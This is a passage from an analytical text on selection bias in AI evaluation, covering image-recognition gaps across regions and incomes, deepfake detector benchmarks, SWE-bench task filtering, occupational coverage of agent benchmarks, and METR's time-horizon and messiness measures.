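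The similar spreads are weaker evidence about ObjectNet than they seem, because the team used every ImageNet validation image in the chosen classes but only those ObjectNet images in which the object was centred and clear after cropping. Even so, the accuracy figures imply that 345 ObjectNet images needed the full ten seconds, compared with 249 from ImageNet. With seven viewers per duration, chance also puts some images in the wrong difficulty group, so true accuracy probably falls more steeply with difficulty than the table shows. For example, an image that 60% of people can recognise in 50 milliseconds would fail to get a majority of seven almost three times in ten.

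Cropping removed the clutter that makes objects hard to find. An earlier study, *How hard can it be?* (2017), used 11,540 whole PASCAL images and measured how long people took to decide whether a given kind of object was present in each. This measure therefore also reflects the number, size and position of the objects.

Viewing time measures difficulty without relying on any model, but it does not define a target population. When Mayo and colleagues say that benchmarks have too few hard images, they mean relative to the range of images people can recognise, and a user's own pictures might be mostly easy. If half of the user's pictures needed ten seconds and the rest followed ImageNet's distribution of viewing times, CLIP's accuracy would be about 84%, compared with 91% on the ImageNet images in the table. This estimate assumes that CLIP is as accurate on the user's pictures as on ImageNet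 images with the same viewing time. CLIP's accuracy at each viewing time is roughly the same on ImageNet and ObjectNet, but ResNet-50's is not. A developer could find the real share of hard pictures by running the same experiment on a few hundred pictures from actual use, which Mayo and colleagues say would cost hundreds of dollars.

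## Natural comparisons: images from other countries, incomes and sources

ObjectNet's random poses show what a classifier depends on, but few homes have objects arranged that way. Researchers can also test the same models on photographs from households that rarely put pictures online. These photographs show scenes that people encounter in daily life, but many things change at once. A kitchen in Burkina Faso may differ from one in Ohio in its stove, lighting and furniture, so it's harder to tell why a model fails.

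### Where web photographs come from

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced photographs in two large web-sourced collections to countries. They could locate about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. Of these, 32% came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. In ImageNet, where they could locate a smaller share, about 45% came from the United States. China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, supplied about 1% and 2% of the pictures in each collection. The pictures they could locate may not be typical of the rest, but the imbalance is very large.

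Newer collections have a similar imbalance. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find place names in the English captions of three collections that developers use for training. Among the pictures they could locate of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, 48% came from the United States, Britain and Canada, 3.8% from Africa and 1.8% from South America. Countries with larger economies tended to have larger shares (a correlation of 0.82). South America's share was much higher, at 26.4%, among pictures with Spanish captions.

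To see whether classifiers do worse on the missing pictures, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these pictures "chain mail". The test probably understates the problem, because the pictures came from web search, which relies partly on image classifiers.

### Dollar Street

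Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items, taken mostly to show how people live at different incomes. For each picture, it records the household's country and monthly income, adjusted for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used 20,455 of the pictures, in 117 classes from 54 countries, to test commercial recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and one model trained on public data. A system was correct on a picture if a human judge thought any of its top five answers matched the label.

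All six systems were more accurate on pictures from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. It was about 15 points higher for pictures from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. Income and country are hard to separate, since poor households are mostly in poor countries, but accuracy also rose with income in the same analysis of 2,221 pictures from India alone.

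All six systems answered "food" when given a picture of soap from a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month, and their other guesses included cheese, bread and turmeric. For soap in a British home, the commercial services gave answers such as "sink", "faucet" and "bathroom accessory". Only IBM's list included a soap dispenser, so most of the services recognised the setting but didn't name the soap. DeVries and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how objects look and where people keep them. A toothbrush, for example, may be in another room if the home has no bathroom.

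### Photographs made to order

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) built *GeoDE*, a controlled but non-randomised collection, by paying more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph objects from 40 classes. They collected 61,940 pictures, with roughly equal numbers for each class in each region. They then tested a small CLIP model and a classifier whose last layer they had trained on ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

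| Accuracy on GeoDE | Europe | Americas | West Asia | Southeast Asia | East Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.8% | 84.4% | 84.0% | 81.9% | 79.9% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet classifier | 69.9% | 68.6% | 69.4% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 62.7% |

Both models did about 7 points better on pictures from Europe than on those from Africa. The selection bias from using only the European pictures would be smaller, with CLIP scoring about 3 points higher than on an even mix of the six regions. Weighting the regions by population would change the 3-point figure somewhat.

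The gaps for some objects are much larger than the average. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves from the Americas but only 67% of those from East Asia. It recognised over 88% of fences in Europe and about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia. For 21 of the 40 classes, the differences between regions were too large to attribute to chance, even after a strict correction for the number of classes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared GeoDE with GeoYFCC, a set of web photographs chosen for geographic variety. A simple classifier could tell which set a picture came from 96.3% of the time, though this could partly reflect the different objects and regions the sets cover. But even when the team plotted pictures of the same object from the same region, the two sets overlapped only slightly. GeoDE overlapped more with Dollar Street, which, like GeoDE, doesn't come from web searches. GeoDE's stoves include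 more models with one or two burners than ImageNet's, and they look more used.

This compares appearance, not difficulty. GeoYFCC's labels are tags, which may be wrong or refer to something in the background, while GeoDE's objects have to fill at least a quarter of the frame. File traces like those Saleknia and Sabokrou found could also help tell the collections apart.

Ramaswamy and colleagues say that requesting particular objects "removes selection bias", because people who post pictures online prefer exciting content to mundane things. Paying for pictures removes that preference, but GeoDE is selective in other ways. Its rules require good light, a clear view and no blur, which probably makes the pictures easier. But the team also chose classes because they were likely to look different around the world, which probably widens the gaps between regions.

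The wording of a request can affect which images are collected. GeoDE's workers at first sent in too few stoves, so the team defined a stove as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction", which leaves out charcoal and wood. Dollar Street's label for stoves includes a picture of charcoal from a home in Togo. GeoDE's definition makes the labels cleaner but excludes the stoves of many poor households.

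### Progress on ImageNet and the gap between regions

If better models closed these gaps, the bias would shrink without any change to the benchmarks. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested whether they do, using 98 models, from early convolutional networks to large versions of CLIP. For each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet, models gained 1.18 points on ImageNet-V2 and 1.46 on ObjectNet, but only 0.53 on Dollar Street.

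On Dollar Street, accuracy improved almost twice as fast for European pictures as for African ones, and the accuracy gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates for all regions, and a model's ImageNet score did not predict the size of its regional gap.

| Gap between Europe and Africa | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet models, average | 14.5 points | 5.0 points |
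| Best CLIP model | 17.0 points | 6.5 points |

Progress on ImageNet therefore widened the gap on one collection and made no clear difference on the other. Income probably explains part of why the results differ. More than half of Dollar Street's African pictures come from low-income homes, but none of its European pictures do. GeoDE's contributors needed a smartphone and access to paid online work, so they were probably better off than the poorest families in Dollar Street.

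Part of the widening may also come from measuring the gap in percentage points. Suppose a weak model recognises 8% of European pictures and 3% of African ones, and a strong model recognises 35% and 19%. The gap roughly triples, from 5 points to 16, but on the probit scale it is about half a unit both times. Accuracy on Dollar Street was low enough for this to matter. One model, a vision transformer, got only 23% of the pictures right. Users experience the wider gap either way, but it need not mean that newer models have become more dependent on European objects.

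In this study, a small amount of relevant data narrowed the gap between regions, but larger web training sets did not. Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of the vision transformer on Dollar Street pictures. Its accuracy on other Dollar Street pictures rose from 23% to 77%, and the largest difference between regions fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. Some of that improvement may come from learning how Dollar Street uses its labels. But accuracy also rose from 65% to 77% on GeoDE, which the model had not trained on, and the gap there fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

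Evidence on vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 is thinner. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, tested models on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The models it rated best gained more points on pictures from higher-income homes. ImageNet accuracy still predicted the models' ranking on Dollar Street well (rank correlation 0.90). ImageNet may therefore be a fair guide to which model will do best on pictures from poorer homes, but a poor guide to how well that model will do on them.

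*Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also found an income gap, but it tested CLIP, a model from 2021. Neither study gives accuracy by region for the chatbots that people now ask about their photographs, so the size of the gap in those chatbots is an open question.

### Labels, photo quality and the mix of objects

The gaps could have causes other than unfamiliar objects, and bad labels are the most serious candidate. Dollar Street sometimes labels objects by their function, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot for keeping food cool, and a "bed" may be a straw mat. A classifier that answers "pot" scores zero, even though it has made no mistake that its user would care about. DeVries and colleagues used human judges, all living in the United States, who could see the photograph but still had to compare the answers with Dollar Street's label.

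Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, checked whether people from different places understood the labels differently. Their annotators had disputed the labels of 2,476 pictures, about 18% of those they examined. The team showed these pictures to annotators from several countries. Those from a picture's own region rejected 49.1% of the labels, and those from elsewhere rejected 46.8%. The team concludes that regional differences in understanding of the labels explain little.

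That rules out a misunderstanding between cultures, but the labels could still be wrong. If people everywhere agree that a clay pot isn't a refrigerator, the two rates will be equal even though the label is wrong. Annotators rejected 83.5% of the disputed "refrigerator" labels and 88.4% of those for "toilet paper". If such labels are more common on pictures from poorer homes, they could widen the gap in results between income groups. A better check would compare results across income groups after leaving out the disputed pictures.

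Nwatu and colleagues tested the effect of labels more directly by replacing them with descriptions of what each object does, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" for "bed". This shrank CLIP's gap between high- and low-income homes by a median of 6 percentage points, which is good evidence that labels explain part of the difference on Dollar Street. They also report that the original label didn't match the object in 38% of pictures, averaged across topics. That estimate is less reliable, because language models both named most of the objects and judged the mismatches. Labels are less of a concern in GeoDE, because its contributors set out to photograph a named object and checkers reviewed every picture.

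Poor photographs are a weaker explanation. Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between image resolution and accuracy on Dollar Street, but resolution is a narrow measure of quality, and a high-resolution photo can still be dark. The same study found that dark lighting, unusual textures and partly hidden objects were especially common among CLIP's errors in low-income homes. Dark lighting, like the clutter in ObjectNet, is more than a flaw in the test, because an app for people with dim kitchens has to handle it. GeoDE's rules on light, blur and framing limit these differences, yet a gap of 5 to 7 points remains.

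The retraining experiment by Richards and colleagues is also evidence against poor photographs as the main cause of the gap. Retraining cut the gap by two-thirds on the same GeoDE pictures, so much of it must have come from something the model could learn, such as what local objects look like. However, the model may also have learned to cope with amateur photography.

Poor homes have fewer things such as dishwashers, so the mix of objects differs with income. DeVries and colleagues put about the same number of pictures into each income group, but that doesn't give the groups the same mix of classes. If the things that poor families own are harder to recognise everywhere, accuracy would be lower for poorer homes even if a given object looked the same in every home. GeoDE controls for this best, with a roughly equal number of pictures for each class in each region. Gustafson and colleagues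 also compared pictures of the same class across incomes. Accuracy fell three times as much for the classes whose pictures varied most between incomes as for those that varied least. Pictures of roofs varied a great deal, while pictures of pens hardly did.

A related explanation is that models do badly on classes with few training examples. Gustafson and colleagues found only a weak correlation, below 0.25, between a model's accuracy on a class and the number of pictures of that class in the ImageNet training set. The count doesn't separate out pictures from poor homes, so this finding doesn't rule out a shortage of them.

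A real gap remains after these checks, but it is smaller than Dollar Street's raw scores suggest. The GeoDE gap of roughly 5 to 7 points is the better estimate for clear photographs of objects that fit their labels. The gap could be larger for the poorest homes, which GeoDE may hardly cover.

### Deepfakes that had circulated online

The same kind of comparison is possible for fake media. Deepfake detectors are programs that judge whether a video, audio recording or picture is AI-generated or AI-altered. Researchers usually test them on fakes that other researchers made with a limited set of methods. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses material that users of social media or the detection site TrueMedia.org flagged as suspicious in 2024. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, both real and fake, from 88 websites.

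They measured detectors by *AUC*, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The first two columns below average three freely available detectors for each medium. The other columns give the best detector after further training on part of the new collection, and the best commercial detector.

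| Medium | Original tests | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best after further training | Best commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report average drops of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The individual scores they list give about the same drops for audio and images, but 41% for video. These percentages understate the failure, because a detector that guesses would lose only half of a perfect score. After the drop, the free detectors could barely tell real from fake.

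The new collection differs from the old tests in several ways at once, including age. Two of the video detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other videos. After they were trained on the new collection, the difference was about 5%. A sampling frame that closes on a certain date leaves out every later method, even if it covered the earlier ones well.

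Selection also makes the new test harder. People often sent material to TrueMedia.org because they couldn't tell whether it was real, so obvious fakes are probably under-represented. The test therefore suits detectors meant for journalists, who need help with material that is hard to judge. But its scores may underestimate how well a detector would screen everything people upload to a social network.

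The labelling, by contrast, raises some scores. Chandra and colleagues discarded items they could not classify as real or fake, which may have removed some of the hardest ones. When they couldn't trace a recording's origin, they labelled it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this probably contributed to the commercial audio detectors' high scores.

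Some of the difficulty, however, comes from conditions that detectors have to handle in real use. Even after further training, audio detectors were 18% less accurate on clips with background music, and they missed many more of the fakes. According to Chandra and colleagues, deepfake makers often add music.

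## Surveys of language and agent benchmarks: which tasks get in

A photograph can get into a benchmark once someone has put it online and other people agree on what it shows. An agent task must meet stricter conditions. Someone has to describe it in writing, supply the files it needs and find a way to score the result. The makers of several well-known agent benchmarks counted the candidate tasks that failed such conditions, and other researchers have surveyed which occupations the remaining tasks come from.

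### How SWE-bench chose its tasks

The tasks in SWE-bench come from *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 of them from 12 Python projects on GitHub. They chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have clearer guidelines and more tests.

SWE-bench kept a pull request only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a written issue, and it changed the project's test files. That left 11,407 candidates. It then ran each candidate's tests before and after applying the developers' fix, and kept the candidate if the software installed and ran and at least one test went from failing to passing. It also dropped tasks whose tests used a function that the fix itself had introduced, since nobody could guess the function's name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the original pull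 requests.

| Project | Pull requests | Candidates | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 |
| scikit-learn | 15,159 | 1,169 | 229 |
| SymPy | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| Astropy | 9,469 | 1,016 | 95 |
| Seven others | 23,124 | 3,388 | 550 |
| All 12 | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

The filters changed the mix of projects. Django, a framework for building websites, rose from 18% of the pull requests to 37% of the benchmark's tasks, while Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, fell from 18% to 8%. Jimenez and colleagues found that success rates varied by project, with a similar pattern for every model, so this change may have affected the models' overall scores.

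These counts don't show whether the filters raised or lowered scores, because they don't include any model's success rate on the excluded pull requests. Many of those were probably small documentation fixes, which an agent would find easy. Others added features under new names, and the rule about new functions excludes much of that work because the tests would be unfair. The sampling frame also leaves out every issue that the developers never resolved. Each SWE-bench task has a fix that the project accepted, but a working programmer also gets bug reports that nobody can reproduce and requests that the team refuses.

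A different mix of tasks might also have changed the ranking of models. In one test that gave models the files to edit, Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama, a smaller model, solved 91. Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved. Some of that mismatch is luck, but it suggests that different tasks were hard for the two models.

### Screening for SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench's automatic filters let in many tasks that an agent could not reasonably solve. One task came from a report that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called "copy". To pass the tests, a fix had to show a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion that the agent could not see.

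OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one developer removed the task. The developers flagged the description in 38.3% of tasks and the tests in 61.1%. With a few other faults included, the screen removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then picked 500 of the rest.

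GPT-4o, using the best agent program OpenAI tried, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's breakdown by difficulty suggests that the score rose because the screening removed both faulty tasks and hard ones.

The developers who screened the tasks also estimated how long each one would take a programmer who could solve it. They put about 22% of the original tasks at more than an hour, but 45 of the 500 Verified tasks, or 9%. OpenAI says it included as many of these long tasks as it could. If it included every long task that passed the screen, about 12% of the long tasks passed, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones.

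That shift explains little of the higher score, however. Even if GPT-4o had failed every long task, cutting their share from 22% to 9% would have raised its score only from 16% to about 19%. A larger share of very quick fixes could have raised it further. But OpenAI also found that agents' scores rose within each level of difficulty, most clearly among the shorter tasks. It found no such rise on SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset of 300 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues had chosen to be more self-contained. The higher scores on Lite seem to come from an easier mix of tasks, while most of the increase on Verified must have another cause.

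OpenAI attributes the rise within levels to the removal of impossible tasks. Many of the rejected tasks probably were impossible, but not all. If all had been, GPT-4o's score would have risen to about 50%, because it would have solved the same number of tasks in a set one-third the size. Its actual score of 33.2% implies that it solved about 8% of the rejected tasks. It may have solved some of these from memory, since the fixes were public, but OpenAI itself says that its filter is likely to be "overzealous".

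Most of the tasks with vague descriptions also had unfair tests. The percentages for the two problems add up to 99.4%, yet only 68.3% of tasks had a serious problem of any kind, so at least 31% had both and at most about 7% had only a vague description. The overlap is probably there because a vague issue leaves several reasonable fixes open, and tests written for one of them reject the others. Vague issues are a normal part of a programmer's job, and a programmer could ask a colleague which fix to make, but a benchmark with an automatic grader has to mark some good answers wrong or leave the task out.

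With fair marking, GPT-4o's success rate on all the original tasks would probably lie between the two scores. The 16% is too low if the tests rejected some correct fixes and rarely accepted wrong ones, and the 33.2% is too high if the excluded tasks are harder than the included ones, as the estimated times suggest.

Workers in the ImageNet vote had to recognise the object, which is also what the benchmark tests, but OpenAI's developers did not have to solve the tasks. They judged fairness and estimated difficulty separately, so the link between passing the screen and being easy should be weaker. Tasks that passed still tended to be easier, perhaps because a careful reader finds more to object to in a task that needs a large fix. The rule was also stricter than ImageNet's majority vote, because any one of three developers could remove a task. If each developer independently objected to one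 sound task in five, almost half of the sound tasks would be removed.

The strict screen did not remove every fault either. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports serious problems in 59.4% of 138 Verified tasks that one of the company's later models did not consistently solve.

### Agent benchmarks and the US workforce

SWE-bench covers one occupation by design. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) asked which occupations agent benchmarks cover as a group. They compared 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with the US labour market, using O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks and activities in 1,016 occupations.

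They gave GPT-5 each task's instructions and a list of O*NET's categories, and asked it to pick all that applied. To save money, they did this for only 10,288 of the tasks, adding tasks from each benchmark until new ones brought in few new categories. Many of the larger benchmarks contributed 300 tasks, so one with 16,833 tasks counted no more than one with 300. The results are therefore a better guide to what a typical benchmark covers than to what all the tasks combined cover.

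Computing and mathematics, which here mostly means programming, dominates the benchmarks but employs only 7.6% of US workers. Management accounts for 1.4% of the mapped examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%. Physical work can explain little of why these three shares are so low. A language model that Wang and colleagues used to classify each occupation's duties rated 88% of management work, 71% of architecture and engineering, and 70% of legal work as digital.

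The benchmarks also concentrate on a few activities. The two most common are getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of US employment when jobs are weighted by how much the activity matters in them. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, but the benchmarks contain very little of it.

Wang and colleagues checked the mapping by hand, but their paper gives two different accounts of the check. In the main text, two people reviewed 90 examples, with agreement of 90.9% on occupations and 89.3% on activities. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. In both accounts, the reviewers judged about nine in ten mappings correct. The graduate students saw the model's answer before judging it, which tends to raise agreement. Some tasks are also ambiguous, such as "Build a music recommendation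 system", which could belong to media or computing.

An error rate of one in ten is too small to change the finding that programming dominates, but it makes the smallest shares unreliable. The 0.3% for law is about 58 of the 19,179 examples the team counted. That total is larger than the sample, presumably because one task can count in several fields. Wrongly assigning just one in 200 of the other examples to law would add more than 58 false legal examples.

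The workforce is also only one possible target population. The 7.6% is a share of all workers, including cooks and drivers, so programming is a larger share of the work a digital agent could do. If programmers give agents more work than other people do, its share of actual requests is higher still. A set of benchmarks that looks badly skewed compared with the workforce might therefore match current use fairly well. Most of these benchmarks were also never presented as representative of work in general. SWE-bench can be a fair test of fixing Python bugs however few Americans do that for a living. The mismatch matters when someone takes high scores on such benchmarks as evidence about office work as a whole.

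Wang and colleagues think some fields are over-represented because researchers favour those where they can easily write the instructions and verify the outcome. The history of SWE-bench fits this explanation, since both its automatic filters and OpenAI's screen require clear instructions and a test that a program can run. But the survey shows only which fields are over-represented, and other causes would produce the same pattern. Most people who build agent benchmarks are programmers, open-source code is free to copy, and companies have been eager to sell coding agents.

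How the skew affects scores depends on its cause. If researchers choose programming because they know it, the tasks need not be easier than other work, but if they choose tasks with clear instructions and checkable outcomes, they may be choosing what agents do best. Wang and colleagues find mixed evidence in records of agents at work. Agents had trouble coordinating with other people, which the benchmarks neglect, but also with finding information, which the benchmarks emphasise. The records come from different agents on different benchmarks, so they are a weak basis for comparing kinds of work.

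### Three benchmarks of paid work

Some newer benchmarks are meant to represent paid work outside programming. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Written by experts in 44 occupations | Past freelance projects | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers |
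| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Files supplied | Only those needed | Only those needed | Many irrelevant ones |
| Condition for success | An expert rates the work as good as a person's, or better | Raters find it at least as good as the freelancer's | A language model finds that it meets every requirement |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

OpenAI's *GDPval* is the most systematic in choosing occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector they aimed to take the five occupations with the highest total pay, counting only those in which at least 60% of the duties are digital. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Every occupation therefore counts equally in the full set, however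 many people work in it.

GDPval excludes tasks that involve talking to other people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge, so the experts who wrote its tasks could not cover everything they do. The prompt also contains all the background, and GPT-5 did worse when the team removed some of it. Other experts rated the tasks 4.4 out of 5 on average for how representative they were, but those ratings apply only to tasks that had met the conditions. A lawyer might rate a memo as very typical of legal work even if she spends most of her day on phone calls.

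Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from projects that clients had paid for. They began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. They excluded categories that involve physical labour, results that take time to appear, or work that raters could not easily judge in a web browser, which left 43. They then paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work and collected 550 projects. Further checks, which removed projects that needed contact with a client, left 240 projects in 23 categories.

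The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video, audio and 3D models, because raters had to be able to open the results in a web browser and judge them by looking or listening. Its excluded categories include back-end programming, the part of an application that users never see. This choice of convenient tasks probably lowered the scores, since it left out much of the code that agents write well and kept the multimedia work that they do badly. SWE-bench, by contrast, was limited to tasks whose answers a program could check, which favoured code. So the convenience that Wang and colleagues describe does not always favour the model, because its effect depends on the kind of grader.

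Mazeika and colleagues compared their projects with a random sample of Upwork jobs and found that both took people about the same amount of time. Few benchmarks include a useful check like this, but it covers only how long the work takes. The freelancers also chose which old projects to sell, and probably offered ones that had gone well.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI projects. Teams of professionals acted out 33 client projects over five to ten days, with emails, research and finished documents. Each project left an average of 166 files. The experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent has to solve by searching those files, most of which are irrelevant to any one task. The benchmark's 160 legal tasks outnumber the roughly 58 legal examples in the survey by Wang and colleagues, which did not include APEX-Agents.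 Adding a single benchmark can therefore considerably change each field's share of such a survey.

While writing a task, the experts could see how leading agents answered it and "adversarially iterate", revising the task until the agents struggled. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks unrepresentative of real work. It almost certainly lowered the scores, because the experts were more likely to finalize a task that agents had failed.

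The revisions may also have affected the ranking. The experts could choose among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%, 18.4% and 18.4% on the finished benchmark. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not in the pool, led with 23.0% and 24.0%. Gemini 3 Pro may fail a task because of a weakness that other models lack. But GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens (pieces of text) as Gemini 3 Pro, so either could have led on neutral tasks too. Grok 4, also outside the pool, scored only 15.2%.

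### Why the scores differ so much

The three top scores come from two models, GPT-5.2 Pro for the 74% on GDPval and Claude Opus 4.6 for the other two. Scores also vary widely for a single model. In the original papers, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and scored 18.3% on APEX-Agents and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The difficulty of the selected tasks may not explain all of this spread, because the benchmarks also differ in how they mark the work and what software they give the agent.

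Changing only how work is marked can move a score by many points. On APEX-Agents, a task has about four requirements on average, and an agent fails if it misses one. Gemini 3 Flash completed 24.0% of the tasks but met an average of 39.5% of each task's requirements. On GDPval, an expert compares two pieces of work and may prefer a flawed one if the other is worse. Raters for the Remote Labor Index also make a comparison, but they must decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The published scores don't show how GDPval's winning entries would do under that rule.

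The agents on the Remote Labor Index also worked with poor tools. According to Brand and Burnham, the agents at first had one hour for projects that took people days, and little of the relevant software. They could not run programs such as Photoshop and had to use weaker substitutes. The benchmark's makers later allowed more time and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so the early limits were not the main reason for the low scores. Brand and Burnham suspect that a set of 79 special tools held the models back on APEX-Agents and that a plain coding tool would have worked better.

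Task length probably explains part of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The average Remote Labor Index project takes 29 hours. But APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three and a much lower top score than GDPval, so length can't explain everything. Irrelevant files, revised tasks and strict marking could each account for some of that gap, but the benchmarks differ in all three ways at once.

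To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one at a time, for instance by applying the same marking rule to all three benchmarks. Even two scores on the same tasks may not be comparable. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran APEX-Agents with its own agent program and each model's default reasoning effort, and warns against comparing the results with the public leaderboard, which uses the maximum effort. The February 2026 scores also cover only the models available then, and developers have since released several stronger ones.

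### How far missing tasks could move a score

A survey of this kind can show that a benchmark has too little of some type of work, but not how well models would do that work, and the covariance identity needs both. Suppose an agent solves 70% of programming tasks, and a company wants it for a workload that is 20% programming and 80% other office work. If the benchmark contains only programming, the agent scores 70%. Even if a survey identifies every missing task, the agent's success rate on the company's workload could be anywhere from 14%, if it fails at all the other work, to 94%, if it succeeds at all of it.

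## Comparisons within agent benchmarks: tidy tasks against untidy ones

Some researchers have used existing benchmarks to find out how agents do on the kinds of work that benchmarks leave out. They either compare tasks that already differ in tidiness or take a tidy task and make it untidier.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. The *50% time horizon* is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length means how long skilled people take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, most of them in software. Of these, 66 are single steps that take people seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from one minute to 30 hours. The other seven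 are machine-learning problems set at eight hours each. For each agent, the team fitted the curve

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

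The suite has filters much like those of other agent benchmarks. A program scores every task, no task involves working with other people or agents, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. Most HCAST tasks also need no images, because models are better with text. This choice makes a task's inclusion depend directly on how well models do on it.

### The messiness score

To see how much such choices matter, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they thought were more common in real work than in benchmark tasks and likely to affect agents' performance. They include having no way to check an answer along the way, mistakes that cannot be undone, and goals only partly stated in the instructions. A task's *messiness score* is the number of these features it has. The HCAST and eight-hour tasks average 3.2, and none scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper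 would score between 9 and 15.

Messier tasks in the suite also tend to be longer, so the team compared each HCAST task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. By that estimate, agents would do 39 points worse on a task with a messiness score of 8 than on an average task of the same length. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success rates that length did not explain.

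This straight line can't extend to much messier work. For a task with a messiness score of 12, at a length where an agent completes half of the tasks of average messiness, it predicts a success rate of minus 21%. The size of the suite's selection bias is also unknown, because it depends on how messy real work is, and nobody has scored a random sample of programmers' work for messiness. If ordinary tasks averaged 4, the suite would overstate success by about 6 percentage points, and if they averaged 6, by about 23.

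The 8-point figure is also only a correlation. Messy tasks may differ from tidy ones in other ways, such as their subject or the tools they require, and any of these could explain why agents fail. Kwa and colleagues also say they chose features partly because current models seemed to struggle with them. This probably makes the correlation too strong, and a poorer guide to models released much earlier or later.

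Untidy tasks can be hard for people too. The comparison partly allows for this, because a task that slows people down counts as longer and so has a lower predicted success rate. The 8 points are the drop in agents' success beyond what this prediction accounts for.

In one small experiment, a change that slowed people down did not lower the agent's success rate. The original task was to find a fact in a folder of reports. The team gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the name given in the question, which differed slightly from the one in the folder, and then guessed. The rise could be due to chance, since there were only about a hundred runs, but one would have expected a fall given the longer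 human time.

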